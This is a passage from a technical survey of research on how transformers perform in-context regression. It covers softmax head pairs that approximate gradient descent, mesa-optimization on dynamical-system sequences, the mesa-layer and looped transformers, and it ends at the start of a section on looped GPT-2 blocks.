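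$$\mu \bar y + \frac{\mu\omega}{n} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target. Now add a head with $-\omega$ and $-\mu$. Its first term is $-\mu\bar y$, which cancels the average, while its second term is the same as before, since the two minus signs multiply to a plus. The terms in $\omega^2$ cancel too. The sum of the two heads is

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{n} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q .$$

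This is one gradient step from zero with step size $2\mu\omega$, except that it subtracts the average input from every example. He and colleagues call it the "debiased" gradient descent predictor.

Take two examples with inputs 2 and −1, targets equal to the inputs, and the query 1. A centred gradient step of size 1 predicts 2.25. (The true answer is 1, so the step is too long for these examples, but the comparison is only between the heads and the step that they imitate.) The table gives the outputs with $\mu = 1/\omega$ for one head and $\mu = \pm 1/(2\omega)$ for two:

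| $\omega$ | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 1.91 |
| 0.1 | 7.23 | 2.23 |
| 0.01 | 52.2 | 2.25 |

As $\omega$ shrinks, the pair approaches the gradient step, and the single head's output grows without limit because of the average target.

### What training finds

He et al. trained single-layer softmax attention models with different numbers of heads, starting from random weights and training for 500,000 steps. Each problem had 40 examples in 5 dimensions, with noise of variance 0.1.

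They looked at the same two matrix products that von Oswald and colleagues had compared for linear attention, $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$. In every head, the part of the first product that compares inputs was close to $\omega$ times the identity, and the part of the second that affects the prediction had one nonzero entry, $\mu$, in the position that reads the targets. Each head is therefore a kernel smoother of the form above, described by two numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$, which always had the same sign.

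With two heads, training produced the opposite pair, with $\omega \approx \pm 0.13$ and $\mu \approx \pm 3.5$, compared with 0.52 and 1.42 for the single head. In a four-head layer, one head was positive, two together acted as the negative head, and the fourth had weights near zero. The values of $\mu$ added up to about zero, and the layer made nearly the same predictions as the two-head layer. He et al. found nearly identical errors for all the layers with at least two heads, and a higher error for the single head. By their approximate formula, the best single head needs about $e \approx 2.7$ times as many examples as the best pair to reach the same error.

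The step size also matches the theory. The best centred step for this problem is

$$\frac{n}{n + (1+\sigma^2)\,d} = 0.879,$$

and the trained pair had $2\mu\omega = 0.887$. The error curves cannot confirm that the layer subtracts the average input. For 40 examples, the best centred step leaves 14.3 per cent of the signal variance and the best plain step leaves 14.0 per cent, and He and colleagues found that the two curves coincide. The evidence for centring is the algebra of softmax together with the measured weights.

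Early in training, the signs matched and the $\mu$ values cancelled. The size of $\omega$ first rose and then fell, while $\mu$ kept growing. The approximate loss explains the late phase, because it keeps falling slightly as $\omega$ goes to zero with $2\mu\omega$ held near its best value. The layer reaches the exact gradient step only in that limit, so a trained softmax layer is always slightly nonlinear. The loss is nearly flat along this path, and where training stops depends on details such as the learning rate.

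He and colleagues also state that the layer is nearly as good as the best possible predictor "up to a proportional factor", but that factor can be large. For their noise level and ratio of dimension to examples, their bound allows an error about 2.1 times the minimum, counting the noise in the target. The factor in the bound grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because one gradient step still leaves an error when least squares leaves none.

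One clear advantage of softmax over linear attention is that its step does not grow with the number of examples. A linear layer adds up the contributions of all the examples, so a layer trained on 40 examples takes a step about twice as long as intended when it gets 80. Its error rose once the number of examples went above 40. Softmax weights sum to one for any number of examples $n$, which amounts to dividing by $n$, and the error of the softmax layers kept falling up to 100 examples, the longest sequences tested. But the step size stays at its trained value of about 0.89, so about 1 per cent of the error would remain however long the sequence became.

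These results do not depend on the exponential function. He and colleagues replaced it with functions that are roughly linear near zero, such as $1 + \tanh(x)$, and kept the division by the sum. The layers again learned a positive and a negative head, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. When the input coordinates were correlated, the heads kept their opposite signs but learned a matrix that reflected the correlations instead of the identity matrix, so the layer took a preconditioned step, as linear attention does.

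### Deeper softmax networks

He et al. show that the two-head approximation extends to any linear attention layer, with $2H$ softmax heads approximating $H$ linear heads as long as the token vectors average to about zero. So the constructions for deep linear networks, including GD++, carry over approximately to softmax networks with twice as many heads.

A deep network may not need the pairs of heads, because its first layer could use a head with $\omega = 0$ to compute $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ and subtract them from every token. The term $\mu \bar y$ then vanishes in the next layer, and a single head with small $\omega$ takes an approximate gradient step. This approximation is less accurate than with a pair, because the terms in $\omega^2$ no longer cancel.

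In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) report results that fit this kind of division of labour, though they interpret it differently. They trained softmax transformers with MLPs on noisy regression in 16 dimensions, where only 4 of the hidden weights were nonzero. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error rose, as a share of the total rise for all heads in that layer. No head stood out in the first layer, but in every later layer one head mattered much more than the others.

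Chen and colleagues then kept all heads in the first layer but only the most important one in each later layer, and trained the reduced network a little further. Predictions read from each of its layers were almost as good as the original network's and better than those of a network with one head in every layer, so the extra heads in the first layer are useful.

Chen and colleagues propose that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run a simple iterative method such as gradient descent. The first layer would estimate how strongly each input coordinate correlates with the targets and enlarge the coordinates that seem to matter. If the network shrinks an irrelevant coordinate to 0.3 of its size, its typical eigenvalue falls to 0.09 of what it was. A few steps of gradient descent then leave its weight near zero, so it adds little noise to the prediction. They proved that a linear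 attention network can carry out this procedure, and that it can have a lower error than plain gradient descent or ridge regression.

The experiments show more convincingly that the first layer works differently from the rest than that it works in this way. Switching off a head shows that the network needs it but not what it computes, and a first layer that centred the data would also differ from the rest. The trained networks beat ridge regression when they had few examples, but any network that trained well on sparse weights could do this.

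In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised in 2024), von Oswald and colleagues trained softmax transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. To test how nonlinear the later layers were, they then replaced softmax attention with linear attention. When the input dimension was large, they could do this in the layers after the first with little loss of accuracy. On this task, the first layer mainly gathers neighbouring items into one token, which requires it to attend sharply to particular positions.

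The test rules out the idea that the later layers pick out the few examples most similar to the query. Such layers would depend on large differences between attention weights, and linear layers could not replace them. The replacement works if the layers use small $\omega$, as in the pairs that He and colleagues found. The result does not apply to problems with few input dimensions, where the replacement hurts performance more.

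### Division by layer normalization

Solving least squares in closed form requires a matrix inverse, and therefore division. Attention multiplies and adds, and gradient descent avoids division through repeated multiplication. Layer normalization, which transformers use mainly to stabilize training, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides the vector by their standard deviation. The exact ridge regression construction of Akyürek and colleagues already relied on this operation.

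The two 2026 papers on regression with one input variable and an intercept, both by Katsuyuki Hagiwara, asked whether a trained network uses it too. In that task, the least-squares prediction at a query $u$ is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the example inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the targets. The network has only two layers of linear attention with two heads each, and its vectors have four entries.

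In the hand-built solution, the first layer subtracts $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ from every token. In the second layer, the heads write the following vector at each position:

$$\big(V,\ \ \epsilon\, C (x - \bar x),\ \ -\epsilon\, C (x - \bar x),\ \ -V\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. The average of the entries is zero. Their standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, since the two middle entries are tiny. Layer normalization therefore turns the second entry into $\sqrt2\,\epsilon\,(C/V)(x - \bar x)$, and the final output map multiplies it back to a normal size. The price is that some weights must be extremely large and others nearly zero.

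The method in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* needs many examples because the query's own token slightly distorts the averages. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* removes this problem by masking the query out of the averages.

Each paper trained ten networks on problems with 50 examples and tested whether the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by follows $V$. Across 1,000 new problems, the correlation between $1/V$ and the reciprocal of that standard deviation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten networks in each paper. Without the mask, the most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51. With the mask, the most accurate network had a correlation of 0.97, but two networks with correlations of 0.35 and 0.46 had lower errors than the other network above 0.9. Training can therefore reach several solutions,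 and most of these networks did not learn to divide by $V$ in this way.

The second paper fits its best network's output with the terms of the closed-form solution and concludes that the network uses that solution. The fit was almost perfect ($R^2$ of 0.99997), and the coefficients were 1, 1 and −1 to within 0.003. But this only shows that the output matches the least-squares prediction, which was the training target in these experiments. The correlation of 0.97 is better evidence, but it comes from a single network. That network spreads the constant part of its prediction over the tokens of all 50 examples, whereas the construction reads everything from the query's token. The paper attributes this difference to the many equivalent forms the weights can take.

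### Nonlinear targets

MLPs let transformers treat some nonlinear problems as linear ones. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict sine waves with random amplitudes and phases, using an MLP to transform the inputs before attention. They compared it with an ordinary MLP whose earlier layers were trained across tasks and whose output weights were updated by a gradient step on each new set of examples. The two models' predictions agreed closely, as did the sensitivities of those predictions to the query.

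The task is closer to linear regression than it looks. For amplitude $a$ and phase $\phi$,

$$a \sin(x + \phi) = (a\cos\phi)\,\sin x + (a \sin\phi)\,\cos x ,$$

so every target is a linear function of the two features $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. An MLP that computes these features turns each task into a regression problem with two unknown weights. The experiment shows that attention can take a gradient step on learned features. It says little about functions that no small set of features can express.

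A more general approach puts the nonlinearity into attention itself. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) describes gradient descent on a function instead of a weight vector. Let $k(x_i, x)$ be a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. Each step changes the current function $f_t$ by

$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) + \eta \sum_i \big(y_i - f_t(x_i)\big)\, k(x_i, x).$$

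The hand-built linear layer does this with $k(x_i, x) = x_i^\top x$. Replacing the dot product with another function of the two inputs gives another kernel, and the tokens can still store the remaining errors $y_i - f_t(x_i)$ in their target slots. The paper argues that this procedure gives the best possible predictor after many steps if the nonlinearity in attention matches the distribution that generated the data. For example, if the targets are values of a function drawn from a Gaussian process, the kernel should be the covariance of that process. The paper also reports theoretical and experimental evidence that transformers learn this procedure in training.

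Softmax attention also divides its weights by a sum that depends on the query, so it does not quite fit the formula. Each layer applies a kernel smoother to the errors left by the previous layers. If $\omega > 0$, the inputs are distinct and the step size is at most 1, the errors on the examples still go to zero as layers are added, so depth helps a softmax network even when every head is only a smoother.

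For classification, dividing by the sum is exactly what the algorithm needs. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and the exponential loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_i \exp(-y_i\, \theta^\top x_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the weight vector of the classifier. The gradient of this loss, divided by the loss itself, is

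$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = - \sum_i \frac{\exp(-y_i\, \theta^\top x_i)}{\sum_l \exp(-y_l\, \theta^\top x_l)}\; y_i x_i .$$

The fractions are softmax weights. If each example's token holds $y_i x_i$ and the last token holds $\theta$, a single softmax head computes this sum exactly and adds a multiple of it to $\theta$, so each layer performs one step of normalized gradient descent.

Zhang and Cao also studied what one such layer learns from a teacher that takes a plain gradient step of size $\alpha$ from a random starting $\theta$. They proved that, with enough examples per task, a layer trained from zero weights learns to take a normalized step instead, of size about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of each input coordinate. For a random starting $\theta$ of length 1, the loss is typically about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the extra factor roughly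 cancels the division by the loss, and the layer's step is almost the same as the teacher's on a typical problem.

They take the difference between teacher and layer as a sign that transformers "may also discover algorithmic mechanisms distinct from the supervising algorithm". A simpler reading is that training found the closest step available to the layer, because softmax weights sum to one and a single head therefore cannot reproduce a plain step whose length changes with the loss.

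## Do transformers trained on next-item prediction solve a regression problem internally?

In most of the experiments so far, the network received input-target pairs followed by a query. A language model receives only a sequence and is trained to predict each next item, so to solve a regression problem it has to build the pairs itself. Transformers trained on sequences from simple dynamical systems seem to do this in their first layer, by pairing neighbouring items. With enough depth, their predictions come close to those of least squares. The evidence on how the later layers compute these predictions is weaker, because several solvers fit the same measurements.

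### The task

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, generated each sequence with a rule of the form

$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}.$$

Each state $s_t$ is a vector, usually of 10 numbers, and a sequence usually has 50 states. Each sequence has its own random orthogonal matrix $W^*$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the states don't blow up or shrink toward zero. The training loss is the sum of the squared prediction errors at all positions.

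A network can treat this as regression because each state is the target for the state before it and the input for the state after it. At position $t$ there are $t-1$ pairs, from $(s_1, s_2)$ to $(s_{t-1}, s_t)$, and $s_t$ is the query. The regression weights form a matrix $\Phi$, and the squared error on the pairs is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=2}^{t} \|s_i - \Phi s_{i-1}\|^2 .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues propose that the layers of a trained transformer use the gradient of this internal objective to reduce it. They call such a procedure a mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues for an optimization procedure that a network learns during training and runs in its forward pass.

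Next-item prediction is harder than ordinary in-context regression because the sequence doesn't mark which items form input-output pairs. The causal mask also means that the same layers have to solve a separate regression problem at every position, each with a different number of examples.

Least squares is still the right benchmark if there is no noise. The pairs determine $W^*$ on the directions the earlier states span. On the directions orthogonal to those, a uniformly random orthogonal matrix is as likely to send a vector to $u$ as to $-u$, so the best prediction is zero, and the smallest-norm least-squares solution also predicts zero there. So here too, agreement with least squares doesn't show which algorithm the transformer uses.

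### Token binding

Von Oswald and colleagues had already studied the pairing step in their 2022 experiments on ordinary regression, where they gave inputs and targets separate tokens and tested whether a transformer could combine them.

They proved that a single attention layer can do this. Each token also carries a positional encoding, a vector that marks its place in the sequence. Suppose these encodings are perpendicular unit vectors. The layer gives each input a query vector equal to the encoding of the next position and uses the encodings as key vectors. The score is then 1 for the next token and 0 for all others, so linear attention copies the target exactly. Softmax attention needs larger scores, because with 20 positions, scores of 1 and 0 put a weight of only 0.13 on the right token, while scores of 10 and 0 put 0.999 on it.

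They then trained a network with two attention layers. Its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two, and training took about ten times as long. Just before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became very sensitive to the next token but stayed insensitive to the others. The first layer probably combines each input with its target, and the second takes the gradient step. They called these findings preliminary and didn't compare weights. But there are few alternatives, because the first layer can hardly take a useful gradient step before the inputs and targets are paired.

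Training failed when the first layer used linear attention, although the proof covers that case. Softmax attention can easily attend to only one position, which seems to make binding much easier to learn.

The same mechanism appears in next-state prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers with seven softmax attention layers, MLPs and layer normalization on sequences with one state per token. After training, a linear probe on the first layer's output recovered the previous state almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier states. The heads in that layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, whatever the states were.

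Two variants of the task require more than pairing consecutive inputs. In one, the network sees only 5 numbers per step from a system whose hidden state has 15. In the other, a fixed neural network transforms the state before $W^*$ multiplies it, so the next state is linear in the transformed state but not in the original state.

| Task | What regression needs | What probes found in early layers |
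|---|---|---|
| Linear, whole state visible | Current and previous state | Both |
| Linear, 5 of 15 numbers visible | Several recent observations | The current observation and about four earlier ones |
| Nonlinear | The right features of each state | Those features, more clearly after training |

Three observations of 5 numbers each would be enough to determine 15 hidden numbers without noise, and more observations help when there is noise. The contents of the first layer thus change with the task as regression requires.

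### One linear layer takes one gradient step

Once each token contains both $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on $L_t$. The construction adds a third slot to each token, which holds an initial prediction $\Phi_0 s_t$. The layer compares the query $s_t$ with each earlier input $s_{i-1}$ and changes the prediction to

$$\Phi_0 s_t + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{t} (s_i - \Phi_0 s_{i-1})\; s_{i-1}^\top s_t .$$

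The sum equals the negative gradient of $L_t$ at $\Phi_0$, applied to $s_t$. Each position computes this for its own part of the sequence, so one layer takes a gradient step on all the regression problems at once.

For example, let $W^*$ be a quarter turn in the plane, so the states are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and so on. Take $\Phi_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 1$. At the third position, the query has a dot product of $-1$ with $s_1$ and 0 with $s_2$, so the layer outputs $-s_2 = (0,-1)$, which is the correct next state. At the fifth position, it outputs $s_2 - s_4 = (0,2)$, which is twice the correct answer, because the inputs have covered each direction twice. No fixed step size suits every length, so the step size in a trained layer has to be a compromise.

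Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on tokens that already paired neighbouring states. Its loss converged to that of one gradient step, and its matrix products had the blocks that the construction requires, plus a faint extra pattern that they attribute to a slightly different objective. With the step size and $\Phi_0$ fitted, the formula reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. The match also held when they replaced orthogonal matrices with ones that shrink the states.

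As with ordinary regression, a single linear layer has few other ways to use its examples, but it can instead store information about $W^*$ in its weights. In a control experiment where every sequence shared the same $W^*$, the trained layer did far better than one gradient step, and its weights no longer resembled the construction. So the match depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

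### When does training reach the gradient step?

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied the training of this layer mathematically. They simplified the system so that each coordinate evolves independently. At every step, the coordinate is multiplied by a random complex number of size 1 that stays fixed throughout the sequence, so the coordinate's size never changes. In their analysis, training follows gradient flow, and the weights start in a diagonal pattern that already has the right shape.

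Training provably reaches one step of plain gradient descent from $\Phi_0 = 0$ if the starting state meets a symmetry condition. This holds if the state's coordinates are independent, with mean zero and finite moments. The symmetry condition keeps the gradients of all off-diagonal weights at zero, so only the step size changes during training.

The learned step can still predict badly. For Gaussian starting states, the layer's predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the training and test sequences are. The reason is that each coordinate keeps its starting size. In this model the layer divides its sum by the number of pairs, so for a coordinate that starts at $a$, a step of size $c$ recovers a fraction $c a^2$ of the right answer in a long sequence. The squared error is then $a^2(1 - c a^2)^2$, and its average over Gaussian $a$ with variance $\sigma^2$ is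 smallest at

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

The average of $c a^2$ is therefore 1/5. This understates the layer's accuracy, because the coordinates with large starting values account for most of the error and are also predicted better. The layer leaves 40 per cent of the squared error. In ordinary regression with standard normal inputs, the curvature is nearly the same for every task when there are many examples, so one step is almost enough. Here the curvature depends on where the sequence started, and more data doesn't change that.

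One step succeeds if the curvature is the same for every sequence. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a starting state whose only nonzero entry is always $c$ or $-c$, for a fixed number $c$.

They also proved that training does not reach plain gradient descent when every sequence starts from a vector of ones. In simulations of this case, the learned matrices had large diagonal entries and smaller ones elsewhere, which suggests a preconditioned step. With Gaussian starting states and small random initial weights, the matrices again became diagonal, but the step size differed between coordinates. The proof thus covers a narrow case, though the simulations suggest that something close to a gradient step is more common.

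### Why deep networks need another construction

Stacking these layers does not give several steps of gradient descent, because the mask makes the residuals in a layer come from different implicit weights. The token for an early pair can use information only from the pairs before it, so its residual comes from a less accurate model than a later position's. A later position that sums these residuals therefore doesn't get the gradient of its own objective. Without a mask, all the residuals in a layer come from the same implicit weights, so the next layer can take another step on them.

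Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by changing the query instead of the residuals. The ridge regression prediction at position $t$ is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{i=2}^{t} s_i s_{i-1}^\top\Big) A_t^{-1} s_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} s_{i-1} s_{i-1}^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I .$$

The sum in brackets, applied to a vector, is one gradient step from zero. So if earlier layers can replace $s_t$ with $u = A_t^{-1} s_t$, a single final step gives the ridge prediction. They can approximate $u$ by repeating

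$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,(s_t - A_t u),$$

since a linear attention layer can compute $A_t u$ with $u$ as the query vector and the earlier inputs as key and value vectors. Each position needs only the original states from the others, and those stay the same from layer to layer, so the mask does no harm.

The procedure the paper describes as preconditioning is gradient descent in another form. Starting from $u = 0$, $k$ repetitions and the final step give exactly the prediction of $k$ gradient steps on the ridge loss, because both multiply the first sum by $\alpha\sum_{j<k} (I - \alpha A_t)^j$. Von Oswald and colleagues also add a momentum term, which makes the procedure Chebyshev iteration, a classical accelerated method. The number of steps needed then grows with the square root of the condition number, which puts the method between plain gradient descent and GD++.

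### What six trained linear layers contain

Von Oswald and colleagues trained six linear attention layers with four heads each on tokens that already contained the pairs. They describe each head by two matrix products with 3,200 entries in total. After training, these products consisted of blocks that were each close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The researchers replaced each block with the identity times the block's average diagonal value, which reduced the description of each head to 16 numbers. A network that averaged these compressed weights with the trained ones had almost the same loss as the trained network.

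This averaging test failed for five layers in the 2022 regression experiments, but the reference there was GD++, which came from theory. Here the reference came from the trained weights, so the test shows that the compression loses little, but not that the network runs the theoretical construction. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed expression is hard to connect to that construction.

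Symmetry is also a simpler explanation for the block structure. If the starting states and the noise have no preferred direction, applying the same rotation to every state in a sequence gives an equally likely sequence. A network that treats all directions alike then has to combine whole state vectors, with coefficients that depend on their dot products, and blocks proportional to the identity do this. Gradient descent has this symmetry, but so do ridge regression, Newton-Schulz and a lookup of similar states.

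The researchers therefore trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position. Some probes were trained to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$, and others to predict a six-step approximation to the transformed query $A_t^{-1}s_t$. Both kinds became more accurate with depth and with the number of earlier states. In the control with one fixed $W^*$, the probes for the transformed query did poorly and hardly improved over the layers.

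The first probe provides little evidence about which algorithm the network uses, since it would succeed on any network that refines its prediction. The second is more specific, because a method that stored an estimate of $\Phi$ wouldn't need the transformed query. But as an earlier section explained, a probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. The transformed query also isn't unique to Chebyshev iteration. In the Newton-Schulz construction of Fu and colleagues, each token holds its input multiplied by an approximate inverse, so the same probe would succeed there.

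The six-layer network's error at each position almost exactly matched that of six steps of the theoretical method. The researchers tuned the method's settings for low error, not to imitate the network, so the match wasn't built in, though this comparison covers only errors.

### Standard transformers

With softmax attention, MLPs and plain tokens, the results were similar. Both kinds of probe improved with depth. On the linear task, the errors of three- and seven-layer networks fell with sequence length almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of the theoretical method did. On the other two tasks, the seven-layer network matched seven steps of the method once the method received the right inputs, either several past observations or the true features. When the states have many dimensions, linear attention can replace softmax attention in all layers after the first with little loss,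 so softmax isn't an obstacle to this account.

The layer count doesn't quite fit the theory, however. The theory's seven steps, six improvements of the query and one gradient step, all start from paired tokens, so a seven-layer network that uses its first layer for binding has only six layers left for them. The two-layer network of 2022 lost a step in this way. A trained layer, with four heads and an MLP, may do slightly more than one step of the theory, or the error curves for six and seven steps may be too close to tell apart. In either case, the match doesn't establish that each layer carries out one step.

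### The mesa-layer

If trained transformers use many layers to approximate ridge regression, a layer that solves the problem exactly could replace them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer. At each position it takes the key vectors $k_i$ and value vectors $v_i$ seen so far and finds the matrix that best maps the first to the second:

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\ \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2 .$$

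It then applies this matrix to the current query vector $q_t$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat\Phi_t\, q_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) R_t\, q_t, \qquad R_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^\top + \tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Without $R_t$, this is linear attention. When $\lambda$ is very small, $R_t$ is close to $\lambda I$, so the mesa-layer approaches linear attention, up to a scale factor that the output matrix can compensate for.

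Computing a new inverse at every position would be expensive. But each position adds only one term $k_t k_t^\top$ to the sum, and the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} - \frac{R_{t-1}k_t k_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1 + k_t^\top R_{t-1} k_t}, \qquad R_0 = \lambda I .$$

We can check this in one dimension, where the first update gives $\lambda - \lambda^2k^2/(1+\lambda k^2) = 1/(k^2 + 1/\lambda)$, the correct inverse. Statisticians call this scheme recursive least squares.

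A single mesa-layer on paired tokens did much better than one linear attention layer, and six linear layers came close to matching it. For plain tokens, the researchers used one softmax attention layer to do the binding, followed by a mesa-layer. This two-layer hybrid predicted better than the seven-layer softmax network on all three tasks. Networks made only of mesa-layers generally did worse than the hybrid, and their binding was less clear.

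Von Oswald and colleagues count the hybrid's success as evidence for their account of standard transformers. They reason that if standard layers approximate least squares, an exact solver should improve the network. But an exact solver would improve the network whatever method the standard layers use, because least squares is close to the best possible method for these tasks. A seven-layer network that used some other good method would also approach the hybrid's error as it got deeper. So the result shows that the solver suits the data and that softmax attention can prepare its inputs. Showing that standard layers contain the solver would require replacing the later layers of a trained network with a mesa-layer and finding that the predictions stay the same, including on unusual sequences where the two could differ.

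Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) also use the layer for language modelling in *MesaNet*. They point out that the recursive version trains slowly because it computes positions one after another, and that it becomes unstable when the layer gradually forgets old data. Their new version finds $R_t q_t$ with the conjugate gradient method. The part of each solver step that takes the most computation has the same form as linear attention, so the layer can process many positions in parallel. With no solver steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with gates that control what it remembers.

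They trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters and report that these predicted the next word better than several recurrent networks and a transformer with the same overall design. Transformers were still better at recalling items from their context. Least squares is therefore a useful building block for language models, but this doesn't show whether ordinary transformers learn it.

### Regression or looking up similar states?

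Induction heads offer a rival explanation of next-item prediction. These are attention heads that find earlier items similar to the current one and copy what came after them. They also need a first layer that combines each item with its predecessor, so the evidence for token binding supports both accounts. The accounts differ in what happens next. For continuous states, an induction head would predict

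$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\, \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\beta\, s_i^\top s_t\big),$$

which is the kernel smoother of the previous section, with $\beta$ in place of $\omega$.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared this kernel smoother with ridge regression for states of 4 to 60 dimensions, using four times as many states as dimensions and the best $\beta$ for each case. Ridge regression's error hardly changed with the dimension, while the kernel smoother's error grew because similar states become rare in high dimensions. For independent random directions, the closest of 16 earlier states in 4 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the current one. In 60 dimensions, the closest of 240 has only about 0.36, so its successor is little help in predicting the next state.

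Lookup can't explain how well trained transformers perform on high-dimensional states, and the success of linear attention in their later layers is also evidence against it. The evidence is weaker for low-dimensional states, where lookup works better and replacing softmax hurts performance more. Induction heads may be better suited to language than to either kind of state, because words often recur exactly.

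### Regression prompts and the early rise in error

In the most informative test, von Oswald and colleagues took transformers trained on dynamical systems and gave them ordinary regression problems, written as a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ with $y_i = W^* x_i$ and independent Gaussian inputs. The networks had never seen a regression problem in this form, but their error eventually fell as the number of examples grew. When one sequence contained two tasks in a row, the networks also learned the second.

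However, the error rose before it fell, as it sometimes does in language models, and it stayed above the error of proper least squares. Token binding explains this, because the first layer pairs every item with the one before it. Besides the real pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the network therefore gets false pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, which have nothing to do with the task. Least squares on the real and false pairs together showed the same early rise.

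With many examples, least squares converges to $W^*/2$. The real pairs pull the solution towards $W^*$, while the false pairs pull it equally strongly towards zero because $x_{i+1}$ is independent of $y_i$. The predictions are then half the correct size, so the error levels off at a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The early rise probably occurs because, with about as many pairs as dimensions, least squares can fit the false targets exactly by using large weights.

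This is stronger evidence than a low error would be, because the account also explains a characteristic mistake on new data. The mistake supports binding followed by some form of least squares, but it doesn't identify the solver, since any solver that minimized the same objective would make it.

The researchers also reduced the mistake without changing the network's weights. They trained one extra token to stand between each target and the next input, and the error fell considerably. With this separator, a target no longer comes directly before an unrelated input. Every false pair instead contains the same fixed vector, which training can adjust to do as little harm as possible. Adding twenty more learned tokens at the start of the sequence further improved the predictions after the first few examples.

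## Do transformers that reuse one layer learn an iterative algorithm?

A transformer with separate weights in each layer can match seven steps of an iterative method without repeating any operation, because each layer can learn a different one. A looped transformer applies the same layer or block several times, so training has to find an operation that works when repeated. If the loop then runs for longer than in training, a real iterative method would keep lowering the error. Small looped networks with linear attention do this, but looped networks of the GPT-2 type hold their error steady at best.

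Shared weights alone are weak evidence that a transformer has learned an iterative algorithm, because the block receives different activations at each loop and so can act differently each time. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of looped language models, describes such a network as either "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights" or "one programme run repeatedly". Running the network for extra loops helps to decide between these descriptions. An ordinary 12-layer transformer can't be tested this way because it has no thirteenth layer.

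### Repeating a trained linear layer

The linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained kept following gradient descent when they applied it repeatedly and scaled each update by 0.75. The loss fell steadily over 50 repetitions. Without the scaling, both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly.

Training optimized the step size for a single step, and that size is too large to repeat, so the divergence is not evidence against gradient descent. Repeating a step of size $\eta$ helps only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2 for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $X^\top X/n$. For 10 standard normal examples in 10 dimensions, the best single step is 0.476, so the limit is $\lambda = 4.2$. The largest eigenvalue exceeds that in a few per cent of tasks. Exceeding the limit hardly matters for one step, but at $\lambda = 5$, 20 repetitions multiply the squared error by about 400,000, and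 a few such tasks dominate the average loss. Scaling the step by 0.75 raises the limit to 5.6, which very few tasks exceed.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a network that applies one linear attention layer twice. It performed better than two steps of plain gradient descent and matched GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step, both on the training distribution and on others. Averaging its weights with hand-built GD++ weights still gave a low loss, whereas the same test had failed for five layers with separate weights. The looped network therefore matches GD++ in mechanism as well as behaviour, and two numbers describe the whole network.

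A ten-loop network also matched GD++ and passed the averaging test, but it did worse than five layers with separate weights. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the separate step size and $\gamma$ that each untied layer can learn. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the condition number falls from 100 to 2.3 by the sixth layer if each layer uses a $\gamma$ suited to its inputs. If $\gamma$ stays at $1/3$, the condition number is still about 13 at the tenth layer, because the large eigenvalue has shrunk and the same $\gamma$ barely affects it. The fast form of GD++ therefore uses different steps at different layers. The Newton-Schulz iteration uses the same coefficients every time, so a looped network could run it at full speed.

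### A looped GPT-2 block

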